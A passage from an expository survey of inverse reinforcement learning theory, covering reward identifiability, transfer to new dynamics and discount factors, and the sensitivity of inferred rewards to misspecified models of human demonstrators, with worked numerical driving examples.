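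*Redistribution* over next states changes the rewards for the different outcomes of an action while keeping their average the same. Suppose an attempt to change lanes succeeds 80% of the time, staying in lane earns 0, and what happens afterwards doesn't matter. A *cautious* reward gives 1 for a successful change and −3 for a failed one, which might force another driver to brake. An attempt is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2. A *perverse* reward gives 0 for success and 1 for failure, so an attempt is again worth 0.2. As long as the success rate stays at 80%, we can't tell the two rewards apart from demonstrations. Redistribution can also assign any reward to an outcome that never occurs, such as a skid on a road that is always dry.

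### What lapses reveal

In the ten encounters with the lorry, lapses showed how strong a preference was. Similarly, if someone with β = 1 picks the better of two actions 73% of the time, the actions' Q-values differ by log(0.73 / 0.27), or about 1. If someone never errs, the difference could be 0.1 or 100.

With more than two actions, a flawless demonstrator reveals even less. Say a driver behind a lorry can overtake (Q = 2), stay behind it (Q = 1) or stop on the hard shoulder (Q = 0). A flawless driver always overtakes, so an observer can't tell whether staying behind is better or worse than stopping. A Boltzmann-rational driver with β = 1 overtakes 67% of the time, stays behind 24% of the time and stops 9% of the time. From these percentages, an observer can work out both the order of the three actions and the differences between their Q-values.

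The general result follows from the same idea. An action's *shortfall* is how far its Q lies below that of the best action in the same state. An observer who knows β can calculate the shortfall of every action in every state from the action probabilities. A policy's expected return is the best achievable return minus the expected discounted sum of its shortfalls. Since the best achievable return from a given start is the same for every policy, the shortfalls alone determine how policies rank.

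In the chain, waiting one step at B and then moving on is worth 0.9 under the original reward, against 1 for moving on at once. Under the reshaped reward, waiting is worth −1 + 0.9 × (−9) = −9.1, against −9. Waiting loses 0.1 in both cases, so a Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 moves on at once with probability 52.5% under either reward. The observer cannot tell the rewards apart, but doesn't need to in order to rank policies, because both rewards give the same ranking.

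Skalse and Abate proved that a Boltzmann-rational policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and redistribution, as does a maximum causal entropy policy. Neither change affects the ranking of policies, so they conclude that a method based on either model will recover that ranking if the model is correct. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch had already worked out the ambiguity for the entropy model with rewards that depend only on the state and action, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021).

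A flawless demonstrator leaves far more open. To build a reward that fits, one can choose any number ψ(s) as the value of each state and then set the rewards so that

E[R(s, a, s′) + γψ(s′)] ≤ ψ(s)

with equality only for the actions that are optimal in s. Here E is the average over next states. The left-hand side is the action's Q and the right-hand side is the best Q available, so the difference between them is the shortfall. For a suboptimal action it can be any positive number. With a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, the observed probabilities would fix it.

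Skalse and Abate proved that, unless the environment has just one state and two actions, there are always rewards that have the same optimal policies but rank the other policies differently. A flawless demonstrator reveals the full ranking only in rare cases. For example, if there is one state with three actions and the demonstrator uses two of them, a policy's rank depends only on how often it takes the third.

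Even the set of optimal policies can be recovered only if the demonstrator is assumed to take each optimal action at least some of the time. If the demonstrator may always pick the same one of several equally good actions, an unused action could be just as good or much worse. A reward of zero everywhere then fits the demonstrations again.

These results assume unlimited data, but with a finite record the amount of noise matters. If the gap in Q is 1 and β = 10, the demonstrator errs about once in 22,000 choices, so a record of ordinary length would probably contain no errors. With β = 0.01, the demonstrator chooses the better action 50.25% of the time, and it would take more than 100,000 choices to reliably distinguish this from random choice. Errors are most useful when they are common enough to count but their frequency still depends clearly on how much value they lose. Simulations with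 irrational demonstrators have found a similar benefit. A wrong β only rescales the shortfalls, but other mistakes in the demonstrator model do more harm.

### Where the ambiguity does harm

An agent that repeats the demonstrated task with the same dynamics and discount factor can use any reward that ranks policies correctly. Skalse and Abate call the ambiguity of the two noisy models unproblematic in this setting. The ambiguity becomes a problem when the agent uses the reward with different dynamics or a different discount factor.

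Suppose first that the agent in the chain plans with a discount factor of γ = 0.88 instead of 0.9. Under the original reward, it still moves from B to C. Under the reshaped reward, moving on earns −9, but waiting forever now earns −1/(1 − 0.88), or about −8.3, so the agent stays at B and never reaches C. Larger potentials make the reward more sensitive to the discount factor. With a potential of 1,000 on B, lowering the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.899 is enough to keep the agent at B.

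New dynamics expose redistribution in the same way. On a busier road, where only half of attempts to change lanes succeed, an attempt is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1 under the cautious reward and 0.5 under the perverse one. An agent with the cautious reward therefore stays in its lane, while one with the perverse reward keeps trying to change lanes and earns more the more often it fails.

Potential shaping on its own is harmless under any dynamics if the discount factor stays the same, and redistribution is harmless under any discount factor if the dynamics stay the same. Allowing only rewards that depend on the state and action rules out redistribution, but new dynamics can still cause trouble. Averaging the potential-shaping term over the next states gives γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s), which is a function of the state and action and so is still allowed, but its values depend on the dynamics under which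 the demonstrations were given.

Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where the rewards rank all policies identically, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. They prove that after any change in the dynamics, even in a single state, some pairs of rewards that both fit the demonstrator's policy have a distance arbitrarily close to 1 in the new environment. The same holds after any change in the discount factor, as long as the agent's actions have some effect on what happens next. Both results apply to all three standard demonstrator models, so noise in the demonstrations does not prevent the problem.

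These are worst-case results, and the rewards that cause the trouble are ones few people would propose, such as 1,000 for passing a waypoint or a bonus for botched lane changes. Skalse and Abate point out that if the true reward is probably simple and the learning method prefers simple rewards, the method may come close to the true reward with high probability, provided the model is reliable on simple rewards. But a preference for simplicity doesn't always help. The two rewards that fitted the driver who always kept 30 metres behind the car in front were equally simple, yet they imply different driving in the rain.

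### Demonstrations under different dynamics

The most direct remedy is to watch the demonstrator in a second environment. In the lane-changing example, let u be the reward for success and v the reward for failure, with staying in lane still worth 0. A Boltzmann-rational driver with β = 1 and the cautious reward attempts the change 55% of the time on the quiet road and 27% of the time on the busy one. These rates correspond to gaps of 0.2 and −1, which gives two equations:

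0.8u + 0.2v = 0.2

0.5u + 0.5v = −1

The only solution is u = 1 and v = −3, so the perverse reward no longer fits.

However, the roads have to differ enough. If the success rate on the second road were 79%, the equations would still have a single solution, but an error of 0.01 in the second gap would move the estimate of v from −3 to −2.2. With the busy road, the same error moves the estimate by less than 0.03.

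*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) summarises the earlier proofs of this kind. Under the entropy model, as few as two environments with sufficiently different dynamics can determine the reward up to an added constant. The proofs assume that the observer knows the demonstrator's exact policy, that the dynamics let the demonstrator keep visiting all the states, and that the reward is the same in each environment. The last assumption would fail for a driver who is more cautious on busy roads because a passenger is nervous, since each environment would then give an equation with a different unknown reward.

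Demonstrations take a lot of effort to collect, so the choice of environments matters. Villin and colleagues let the learning algorithm choose them from a finite list. They assume a maximum-entropy expert with a known level of noise and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. The algorithm first goes through the list in turn to get a rough estimate of the weights. It then looks for the environment where the expert's behaviour is most sensitive to the combination of weights that is still most uncertain. In the lane-changing example, recordings from the quiet road determine 0.8u + 0.2v but not u and v separately. A second road with an 80% success rate would add nothing, so the algorithm would choose one with a very different rate.

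Villin and colleagues proved that, after the warm-up, the worst loss of return across the listed environments shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The number of listed environments affects the length of the warm-up but not this rate. In an environment not on the list, part of the loss may never go away, because it comes from features of the reward that none of the listed environments reveals.

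They also ran simulations, each with 20 random seeds. In one set, the algorithm had a list of 100 small mazes with rewards in three places. Without the warm-up, it performed as well after 20 demonstrations in mazes it actively chose as it did after 100 when it took the mazes in turn. It often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. These mazes are informative because an entropy-maximising expert who can't reach any goal wanders at random, which shows that all the squares within reach are equally rewarding.

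Other simulations used random environments with 20 states and five actions. After 100 demonstrations on a list of ten very unevenly related environments, Villin and colleagues tested the learned rewards in 1,000 new ones. The worst loss of return was 0.126 with active choice and no warm-up, 0.136 with the warm-up, and 0.196 when the algorithm took the environments in turn. With demonstrations from just one environment, it was 0.244 for IRL and 0.200 for behaviour cloning. Cloning also beat single-environment IRL when the environments on the list were evenly diverse (0.151 against 0.182). In these tests, inferring a reward transferred better than copying actions only when the demonstrations came from several environments.

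The guarantee does not cover the version that performed best, which had no warm-up. The simulated experts also followed the assumed model exactly, and the environments were small enough to solve without approximation. Active choice only makes sense where the environment is easy to change, as in a driving simulator or a laboratory where a researcher can swap one object for a heavier one. It would not work for studying drivers on a real motorway, which researchers cannot rearrange.

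### Choosing a central reward

Sometimes the data come from only one environment and no more are available. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, ask which of the fitting rewards an agent should use in a new environment. They sort existing methods into three groups. The first uses any fitting reward, which often fails in experiments. The second chooses the policy with the smallest loss under the least favourable fitting reward, but this can be too cautious and is hard to compute. The third minimises a weighted average of the loss over the fitting rewards.

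Lazzati and Metelli favour the average, which also lets the agent plan only once, with the *centroid* (the mean) of the fitting rewards. This works because a policy's expected return is a weighted sum of the individual rewards, so its average return over many rewards equals its return under the average reward.

However, an average needs a bounded set, and the set of fitting rewards is unbounded. The obvious choice is to let every reward lie between −1 and 1 and treat all such rewards as equally likely. Lazzati and Metelli show that this choice favours some policies over others, even though it seems neutral.

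Suppose a driver on a motorway can stay there, or leave for a town, remain in it and choose one of two activities. Each of the four options has its own reward per step, drawn at random between −1 and 1, and γ = 0.9. Staying on the motorway is optimal if its reward is at least 0.1 times the reward for leaving plus 0.9 times the better of the two rewards in town. The better of two random draws averages 1/3, so this threshold averages 0.3, and staying is optimal only 35% of the time. Before seeing the driver do anything, an observer with this prior expects the driver to leave, because the town offers two chances of a high reward. Lazzati and Metelli correct for this by choosing the bounded set so that every policy the demonstrator might follow is equally likely in advance. They derive formulas for the resulting centroids under all three standard demonstrator models and give an algorithm that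 estimates the centroids from recorded demonstrations.

The method still needs the right demonstrator model, and a central reward can be wrong. In the lane-changing example, behaviour on the quiet road is consistent with every reward that satisfies 0.8u + 0.2v = 0.2. If u and v must lie between −3 and 3, the plain average of these rewards (without Lazzati and Metelli's correction) is u = 0.25 and v = 0. With this average reward, trying to change lanes on the busy road is worth 0.125, so the agent tries. A driver with the cautious reward would usually stay in lane.

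## Proofs about demonstrators whose errors are unknown or wrongly modelled

All the proofs so far assume that the observer knows the rule by which the demonstrator errs. With human demonstrators, nobody knows that rule.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that unlimited data would not be enough to infer a person's goals. He imagines an observer with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer has to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano calls this the "easy" goal inference problem because it leaves out every practical difficulty, but he considers it far from solved.

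Suppose the table shows that a driver always brakes late. The driver may enjoy hard braking, or may misjudge distances and prefer to brake earlier. Both explanations fit every entry in the table, but they call for different behaviour from an agent that drives for this person.

Machine-learning researchers usually choose between models by how well they predict. That doesn't help here because, as Christiano points out, a perfectly accurate model of a person leads the agent to reproduce everything the person does, including the mistakes. To do better than the person, the agent must know which behaviour to discard, and it can get that only from the model of the person's errors. Christiano therefore calls this model "the main affair".

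Christiano accepts that simple error models are good enough for narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that they would work for designing a city or running a company. He also thinks that describing how people depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals may be no easier than describing human behaviour as a whole.

### Any reward can fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, formalize this problem by describing a person as a *planner* applied to a reward. The planner p takes a reward function R and returns a policy, so it contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer knows the policy π exactly and looks for a pair (p, R) such that p(R) = π.

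Take a driver who always overtakes slow lorries. At least three pairs fit:

- a rational planner with a reward R that favours speed
- an anti-rational planner, which always picks the worst action for its reward, with the reward −R
- a fixed habit, which leads to overtaking whatever the reward is, with a reward of zero everywhere

To help this driver, an agent should shorten the journey if the first pair is right and lengthen it if the second is. If the third is right, nothing the agent does matters to the driver.

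The fixed habit produces the same policy from every reward, so it fits the behaviour when paired with any reward function. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a *no-free-lunch* result, a name for theorems showing that learning is impossible without assumptions.

Recordings from more environments don't help either, because an anti-rational driver with the reward −R behaves exactly like a rational driver with the reward R on every road. A second road with different dynamics could separate the cautious lane-changing reward from the perverse one, but that was because the observer knew how the driver's reward produced behaviour.

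Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 2017 theorem by Everitt and colleagues that, whatever policy an agent adopts, there is some reward under which it loses at least half as much as the worst policy could lose. For example, suppose two actions earn 1 and −1 under R, and therefore −1 and 1 under −R. Choosing the wrong action loses 2. An agent that tosses a coin loses 1 on average under either reward, and an agent that leans towards one action loses more than 1 on average if the true reward favours the other.

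### Why simplicity does not pick out the right pair

Countless theories fit any set of data, and scientists usually choose among them by preferring simple ones, a rule often called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether this rule would select the right planner and reward. They measured the complexity of a planner-reward pair by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Their argument has four steps.

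1. Take a program that outputs any fitting pair. One more instruction, which applies the planner to the reward, turns it into a program that outputs the policy. No fitting pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. Take the shortest program for the policy. A short addition ("ignore the reward and return this policy") turns it into a program for the fixed habit with zero reward. That pair is therefore about as simple as a fitting pair can be.
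3. The same holds for a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, combined with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else. According to this pair, the person intended every mistake.
4. Two changes of sign turn a program for (p, R) into a program for the opposite pair, (−p, −R), where −p is the planner that treats every reward as its negative. The two pairs are therefore about equally complex.

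Preferring simpler explanations therefore does not clearly favour the explanation most people would accept over its exact opposite, or over explanations that contain no information about what the person wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the reasonable pair is much more complex than the empty ones. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A planner that separates a person's preferences from their biases has to include the size of every such effect. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and one person's answers may depend on the order of the questions. Describing one particular set of judgements therefore takes information that the behaviour doesn't contain. This part of the argument is a conjecture, since nobody has a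 formal definition of a reasonable pair.

The formal part also has a weakness, because program length depends on the programming language. A contrived language could give the right pair a one-character name, so Armstrong and Mindermann consider only languages in which the conversions above are short. But if each extra bit of program halves a pair's prior probability, a pair only ten bits longer is about 1,000 times less likely. A simplicity prior could therefore strongly favour R over −R, or just as easily −R over R, depending on details of the language that have nothing to do with the person.

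### What psychology can add, and what it costs

People constantly work out what others want, and they often reach the same answer. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions* about each other, which go beyond simplicity and were not learned from observation. They expect a few of these assumptions to be enough to infer the rest from data.

One way to infer a person's reward might be to look at how they reach a decision. In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob. Her hand is very strong, but Bob has been betting with great confidence. She calls. She may want Bob's money, or she may be attracted to him and want to flatter him by letting him win. In this hand, the two rewards are exact negatives of each other. She wants the money if she calls because her cards will probably win, and she wants to please Bob if she calls because his confidence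 suggests that he will win. Her reasoning can therefore show which reward she has when her action doesn't, but only if the observer knows which processes in her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob's confidence.

One can also assume that people make particular kinds of mistake. Steinhardt and Evans consider someone with nine days to finish a tedious paper. Doing the work lowers the person's utility by 1, and the observer wants to know how much the person values finishing. Since delay brings a small penalty, a fully rational person would do the work on the first day or not at all, but this person does it on the last day.

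Steinhardt and Evans compared two demonstrator models on this record. The first assumed rational planning with random errors. After six days of waiting, it implied with near-certainty that finishing was worth less to the person than the effort. Once the person finished, the whole record looked like noise under this model, and the estimate returned to roughly its starting value. The second model also allowed for *hyperbolic discounting*, a tendency to give too much weight to the immediate future, and never led to confidence that the person didn't care about the paper.

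The second model is more believable because most people know procrastination from experience, but the record does not show that the waiting was a mistake. When an observer relies on psychology in this way, the inferred reward depends partly on their own views about people, so errors in those views lead to errors in the reward. For example, if someone walks to a café that has already closed, an observer who assumes that the person knew the opening hours will infer that they wanted a walk.

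Predictive accuracy may not reveal such errors. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100. A model in which this person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model with the correct goal could predict every day correctly, but if it is slightly wrong about how the task leads to the goal, its accuracy could fall below 99%. Selecting the most accurate model would then give the wrong reward.

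### Slips that have nothing to do with the stakes

The inferred reward can be badly wrong if the observer misunderstands when the person makes mistakes, even after correctly assuming that the person wants what they usually choose and that the exceptions are mistakes.

Suppose a driver uses a touchscreen in a shaking car. Whenever the screen shows two buttons, the driver hits the wrong one 10% of the time, whatever is at stake. On one screen, the driver picks a radio station, and the better station is worth 0.1 more. On another, which appears after an accident, the driver can call an ambulance or dismiss the message, and calling is worth 100 more.

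An observer who assumes the driver is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 infers each gap from the ratio of right to wrong choices. This ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9 on both screens, so the observer infers a gap of ln 9, or about 2.2, for both the radio and the ambulance. The radio estimate is 22 times too high, and the ambulance estimate is about 45 times too low.

An agent that only has to press the buttons would do well with this reward, because it would pick the better station and call the ambulance every time. Skalse and Abate (2023) proved the general result in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If a demonstrator takes every action at least occasionally, the Boltzmann model leads to the right optimal policies exactly when the demonstrator chooses the best action in each state more often than any other. A model that assumes a flawless demonstrator isn't robust to any misspecification.

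Problems arise when the agent has to compare one mistake with another. Suppose it can redesign one of the two screens to prevent slips there, and the driver picks a station 100 times for every emergency. Under the inferred reward, fixing the radio screen saves 100 × 0.1 × 2.2 = 22 over the same period in which fixing the ambulance screen saves 0.1 × 2.2 = 0.22. The agent therefore redesigns the radio screen, although the true savings are 1 for the radio and 10 for the ambulance.

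More data would not reveal the problem, because any policy that gives every action a positive probability is Boltzmann-rational for some reward. If the observer places no restrictions on the reward, the model fits the touchscreen record perfectly.

A wrong value of β does not cause this problem, because it only rescales the gaps. Skalse and Abate proved that, under the Boltzmann model, this is the only mistake about the demonstrator that never affects the ranking. The same is true of the equivalent error in the entropy model's own noise parameter. But the same β has to apply in every state. To fit the touchscreen driver's true preferences, β would have to be about 22 for the radio and 0.022 for the ambulance.

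### How small errors can lead to a very different reward

The 2023 theorems treat two rewards as either equivalent or not, so they don't distinguish slight errors from disastrous ones. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate instead used their measure of the distance between two rewards, which runs from 0 if the rewards rank policies identically to 1 if they rank them in opposite order. A distance of 0.5 means that the rewards are more or less unrelated, as almost all pairs are.

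They first describe every error that the Boltzmann model tolerates. The inferred reward is guaranteed to be within a distance ε of the true one exactly when the demonstrator acts like a Boltzmann-rational agent whose reward is within ε of the true one. The touchscreen driver acts like a Boltzmann-rational agent whose reward gives the radio and the ambulance equal importance, and that reward is far from the driver's real one.

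Skalse and Abate proved that nearly correct predictions don't make a model safe if its behaviour changes continuously with the reward, as in the Boltzmann and entropy models. In any such model, some rewards with almost opposite rankings produce policies whose action probabilities differ by less than any chosen amount, however small. With β = 1, for example, a driver overtakes 50.25% of the time if the reward favours overtaking by 0.01, and 49.75% of the time if it disfavours overtaking by the same amount. A shift of half a percentage point therefore reverses the inferred preference, and a finite record could easily produce such a shift by chance, even if the model is exactly right.

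Excluding rewards with small numbers doesn't solve this, because adding the same large potential-shaping term to both rewards makes their numbers large without changing the behaviour. A demonstrator who hardly cares about overtaking may choose almost at random, and loses little from the reversal. But a demonstrator may also choose almost at random when the stakes are high, because the task is very difficult for them. Since behaviour depends only on the product of β and the gap, the observer can't tell the two cases apart.

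The theorem on discounting concerns an observer who is wrong about the demonstrator's discount factor. Take the chain A → B → C again, where entering C earns 1, and let the agent also step back from B to A. Suppose the demonstrator uses γ = 0.9 and the observer assumes 0.89. A potential of 30 on B changes the step rewards to

A → B: 0.9 × 30 = 27

B → C: 1 − 30 = −29

B → A: 0 − 30 = −30

With γ = 0.9, this reward leads to the same behaviour as the original one. Reaching C is worth 0.9 under both, and cycling between A and B forever is worth 0. But an agent that uses 0.89 with the reshaped reward gets

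reaching C: 27 − 0.89 × 29 = 1.19

cycling: (27 − 0.89 × 30) / (1 − 0.89²) = 1.44

It therefore cycles forever, whereas with the original reward it would go to C.

The demonstrator's true reward could be either of these. The behaviour is the same in both cases, so the observer infers the same reward. If the two candidates are nearly 1 apart, the inferred reward must be nearly 0.5 or more away from at least one of them. As before, an even smaller error is enough with a larger potential.

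Evaluating the result with the demonstrator's own discount factor doesn't help. The observer assumes a factor of 0.89, so it can't rule out a reward reshaped with 0.89 and a potential of −30 on B. Under this reward, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 values cycling at 1.58 and reaching C at 1.20, so it prefers to cycle.

Skalse and Abate proved that for all three standard models, any error in the discount factor, however small, can put the inferred reward at a distance of 0.5 from the true one. The only exceptions are environments where actions don't affect what happens next. This matters in practice because published estimates of how steeply people discount the future vary widely, and IRL researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily.

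The theorem on dynamics is the same except that redistribution takes the place of potential shaping. Skalse and Abate illustrate it with a slippery grid whose edges wrap around. A step to the right ends directly to the right, diagonally up and to the right, or diagonally down and to the right, each with probability 1/3. Steps in the other directions slip in the same way. Suppose one reward gives 1 for any move that ends further right, while another gives −1 for a move directly to the right and 2 for a diagonal one. Both have the opposite signs for moves to the left and give 0 for moves straight up or down. The average reward for a step to the right is 1 under both, since (1 + 1 + 1)/3 = (−1 + 2 + 2)/3, and the demonstrator behaves identically. On firm ground, going right is better under the first reward and going left is better under the second. An observer who doesn't know that the ground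 was slippery may therefore infer a reward far from the true one. This can happen even if the observer is wrong about only one action in one state.

These theorems hold only for a wide range of candidate rewards. Skalse and Abate (2023) give an example of a restriction that removes the problem with discounting. If the reward is positive for a single transition and zero for all others, the discount factor doesn't affect which policies are optimal. Such restrictions help only if they don't exclude the true reward.

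### A bound on the error in the reward

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They describe the reward by a list of parameters θ, such as the weights on speed and lane changes. The observer chooses the parameters θ̃ that make the recorded actions most likely under the assumed model, and the error is the squared distance between θ̃ and the true parameters θ*. They measure the error in the demonstrator model by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*

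D(p‖q) = Σ p(a) log(p(a)/q(a))

where p(a) is the probability that the demonstrator takes action a, and q(a) is the probability according to the model. The divergence is 0 if the two agree and large if the demonstrator does things that the model treats as almost impossible. On the touchscreen, a Boltzmann model with β = 1 and the true gaps gives the better station a probability of 52.5% and calling the ambulance a probability of almost 100%. The real figure is 90% for both. The divergence is 0.33 for the radio and 9.7 for the ambulance, so by this measure the model is very wrong about the ambulance.

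Hong and colleagues also prove a pessimistic theorem for continuous actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel. For any assumed model and any set of recorded actions, they construct a demonstrator who is arbitrarily close to the model in every state and for every parameter value. The recorded actions are this demonstrator's most likely actions, yet the squared error in the inferred parameters is more than half its largest possible value.

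The proof constructs a demonstrator with an extra preference for actions in extremely narrow ranges around the recorded ones. If the recording contains an angle of 12.3 degrees, the demonstrator favours angles within a tiny fraction of a degree of 12.3, but only if the true parameters take particular values. The ranges are so narrow that they hardly affect the divergence, yet every recorded action falls inside one. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, since a person's biases would have to match the recording exactly.

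Their main theorem excludes such cases by assuming that policies are *strongly log-concave* in the parameters. This means that if one plots the logarithm of an action's probability against a parameter, the curve bends downwards everywhere, at a rate of at least some constant c > 0. Hong and colleagues explain the idea with ice cream. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, a higher reward for chocolate should never make them switch to vanilla. Under this assumption,

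average of ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · average of D(demonstrator‖model)

The average on the left is over possible sets of demonstrations, and the one on the right is over the states the demonstrator visits, with the true parameters in the model. The squared error therefore grows at most in proportion to the model's error.

With unlimited data, the inferred parameters θ̃ maximize the average log-likelihood. Because the log-likelihood curve bends at a rate of at least c, its value at θ* is below the maximum by at least (c/2)‖θ̃ − θ*‖². This difference can't exceed the divergence, because no parameters can predict the demonstrator better than the demonstrator's own probabilities do. Together, these two limits on the difference give the bound.

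For example, suppose a driver's true gap between overtaking and staying behind is 1. The Boltzmann model with β = 1 predicts overtaking 73.1% of the time, but the driver overtakes 75% of the time. The observer therefore infers a gap of ln 3, or about 1.10. The squared error is 0.0097 and the divergence is 0.00093. If the observer knows the gap lies between −2 and 2, c is 0.105 and the theorem limits the squared error to 0.018. If the gap could be anywhere between −10 and 10, c is only 0.000045 and the limit is about 41, which is almost useless for a gap of this size. As with flawless demonstrators, behaviour reveals little about the size of a preference when errors are very rare.

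Log-concavity can fail even in simple tasks. Hong and colleagues give an example with nine squares in which going up from the centre is best when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Someone who nearly always goes up could have a very low or very high θ, so a slight error in the model could move the estimate from one end of the range to the other.

### Why the two results differ

Hong and colleagues also consider an observer who is wrong about the discount factor. If the observer assumes γ̃ and the demonstrator uses γ*, they bound the average divergence by

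2 · |A| · R_max · |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*))

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max is the largest reward, ignoring signs. They prove a similar bound for errors about the dynamics. As the mistake shrinks, so does the bound, whereas Skalse and Abate's distance can stay at 0.5 however small the mistake is.

One reason is the cap on rewards, which limits how large a potential they can contain. With two actions and a cap of 1, the bound for a discount factor of 0.89 against 0.9 is about 3.6. With the chain's reshaped reward, which needs a cap of 30, the bound is about 109. Even the smaller bound is roughly eleven times the divergence for the radio, so it guarantees very little. The error in the discount factor would have to be about 0.000025 to bring that bound down to 0.01. The true divergence may be far below the bound, and Hong and colleagues found a much gentler relationship in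 simulations and in a test with human data.

A more important reason is that Hong and colleagues assume identifiability, meaning that the correct demonstrator model would lead to a single set of parameters. They treat ambiguity as a separate question. Strong log-concavity also requires identifiability, because a curve that bends downwards everywhere has only one peak. If the potential on B were one of the parameters, changing it would not affect the likelihood, so c would be 0 and the theorem would not apply. Their assumptions therefore rule out the pairs of rewards behind Skalse and Abate's theorems on discounting and dynamics. Skalse and Abate object that real problems rarely have a unique best-fitting reward and that nobody has established how often log-concavity holds.

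The papers also measure distance differently. Gaps of 0.01 and −0.01 are close as parameters but give opposite rankings of the two actions, while doubling every reward moves the parameters a long way and leaves the ranking unchanged. Skalse and Abate's distance first removes the effects of potential shaping, redistribution and scale. A small distance is then necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss when an agent optimises the inferred reward in that environment. Hong and colleagues chose not to bound the loss in performance because they wanted a result for unknown test environments, in some of which a small disagreement between rewards causes a large loss.

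Skalse and Abate's theorems concern the worst case, so a single pair of rewards can rule out a guarantee even if most rewards cause no trouble. The theorems give reason to doubt any claim that IRL must recover a person's preferences because its model is nearly right, but they do not show that large errors are common. The bound by Hong and colleagues concerns an average over the states that the demonstrator visits. It is useful to an engineer who has chosen a few features and checked that each weight has a distinct effect on behaviour. A better demonstrator model lowers the upper limit on the error in the inferred reward, but the error itself could rise for a while beneath that limit. The bound therefore does not strictly establish Hong and colleagues' conclusion that a better model steadily improves the inferred reward.

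The engineer also can't measure the divergence in the bound directly, because it compares the demonstrator's behaviour with the model's predictions under the *true* reward. A model may fit the late-braking driver perfectly with a reward that favours hard braking. If the driver actually misjudges distances, the same model with the true reward would predict earlier braking, and the divergence would be large.

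## Formal models of demonstrators and rewards that change

So far the demonstrator has had one reward and one fixed way of pursuing it. Suppose instead that the driver who brakes late begins, over three months, to brake earlier. At least three explanations fit the log:

- The driver always wanted gentle stops and has learned to judge distances. The reward is fixed, but the demonstrator is still learning.
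- The driver used to enjoy hard braking and no longer does. The reward has changed.
- The car displays a score for each stop, and the driver has come to care about the score. The system has changed what the driver wants.

In all three cases, an agent that drives for this person today would probably brake early. But the observer should treat the old records differently depending on the explanation. If the driver was learning, the reward hasn't changed and the early stops include mistakes. If the reward changed, the early stops were accurate evidence of the old reward but are now out of date. If the display caused the change, it isn't obvious that the observer should trust the recent stops more than the early ones.

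### What pooling does to a goal that switches

An animal that repeatedly chooses between water and its nest might pick water 95% of the time when thirsty and the nest 95% of the time when sated. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, the preferred option's reward is higher by ln(0.95/0.05) = ln 19, or about 2.9, in both phases.

If the recording covers both phases equally, the animal picks water half the time overall, and fitting a single reward gives a gap of ln 1 = 0. The observer concludes that the animal is indifferent, although it has a strong preference at every moment. A longer recording makes the estimate more precise but does not move it away from zero.

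With unequal phases, the result looks more sensible but mostly reflects the share of time the animal was thirsty. An animal that is thirsty 70% of the time picks water in 68% of its choices, which gives a pooled gap of 0.75. If it chose correctly 99% of the time in each phase, the true gap would rise to 4.6, but the pooled gap would rise only to 0.83.

An observer who can measure thirst can simply make it part of the state. One fixed reward function, under which water is valuable to a thirsty animal, then fits both phases. Whether a reward "changes" therefore depends partly on what the observer counts as the state. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, call it debatable whether satiation is a change of reward and find it strange to describe a change of belief that way. The problem is harder when the observer can't see the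 change, as in many recordings of animals, and has to infer the phases from behaviour.

### Demonstrators who are still learning

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) analyses the case where the reward is fixed but the demonstrator has yet to discover it. The demonstrator is a learner that repeatedly takes an action and sees its reward. A predictor sees only the actions and has to estimate the reward function R* after each step. How well the predictor can do this depends on how the learner learns, and the paper considers two possibilities.

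A *no-regret* learner may learn in any way it likes, provided that its mistakes become negligible on average. Its *regret* after T steps is the reward it would have earned by always taking the best action, minus the reward it did earn:

Regret = T · max R*(a) − (R*(a₁) + … + R*(a_T))

The learner is no-regret if this total grows more slowly than T. Suppose a commuter has two roads home, worth 1 and 0, and takes the worse one on trips 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512. After 1,000 trips the regret is 10, or 0.01 per trip.

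A *Boltzmann* learner acts Boltzmann-rationally on R̂, its current estimate of the reward. The error in R̂, summed over all steps, must also grow more slowly than T. This learner keeps making mistakes even when its estimate is perfect. Abdel Sadek and colleagues stress that these mistakes reflect an inability to optimise rather than exploration.

They measure the predictor's error in three ways. The weakest measure is the reward lost by taking the action that looks best under the predicted reward. A stricter one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the Boltzmann policies for the predicted and true rewards. The strictest is the largest difference between the predicted and true reward of any action. In each case the predictor succeeds if its total error grows more slowly than the number of steps. The results are the same for a single repeated choice as for problems with many states:

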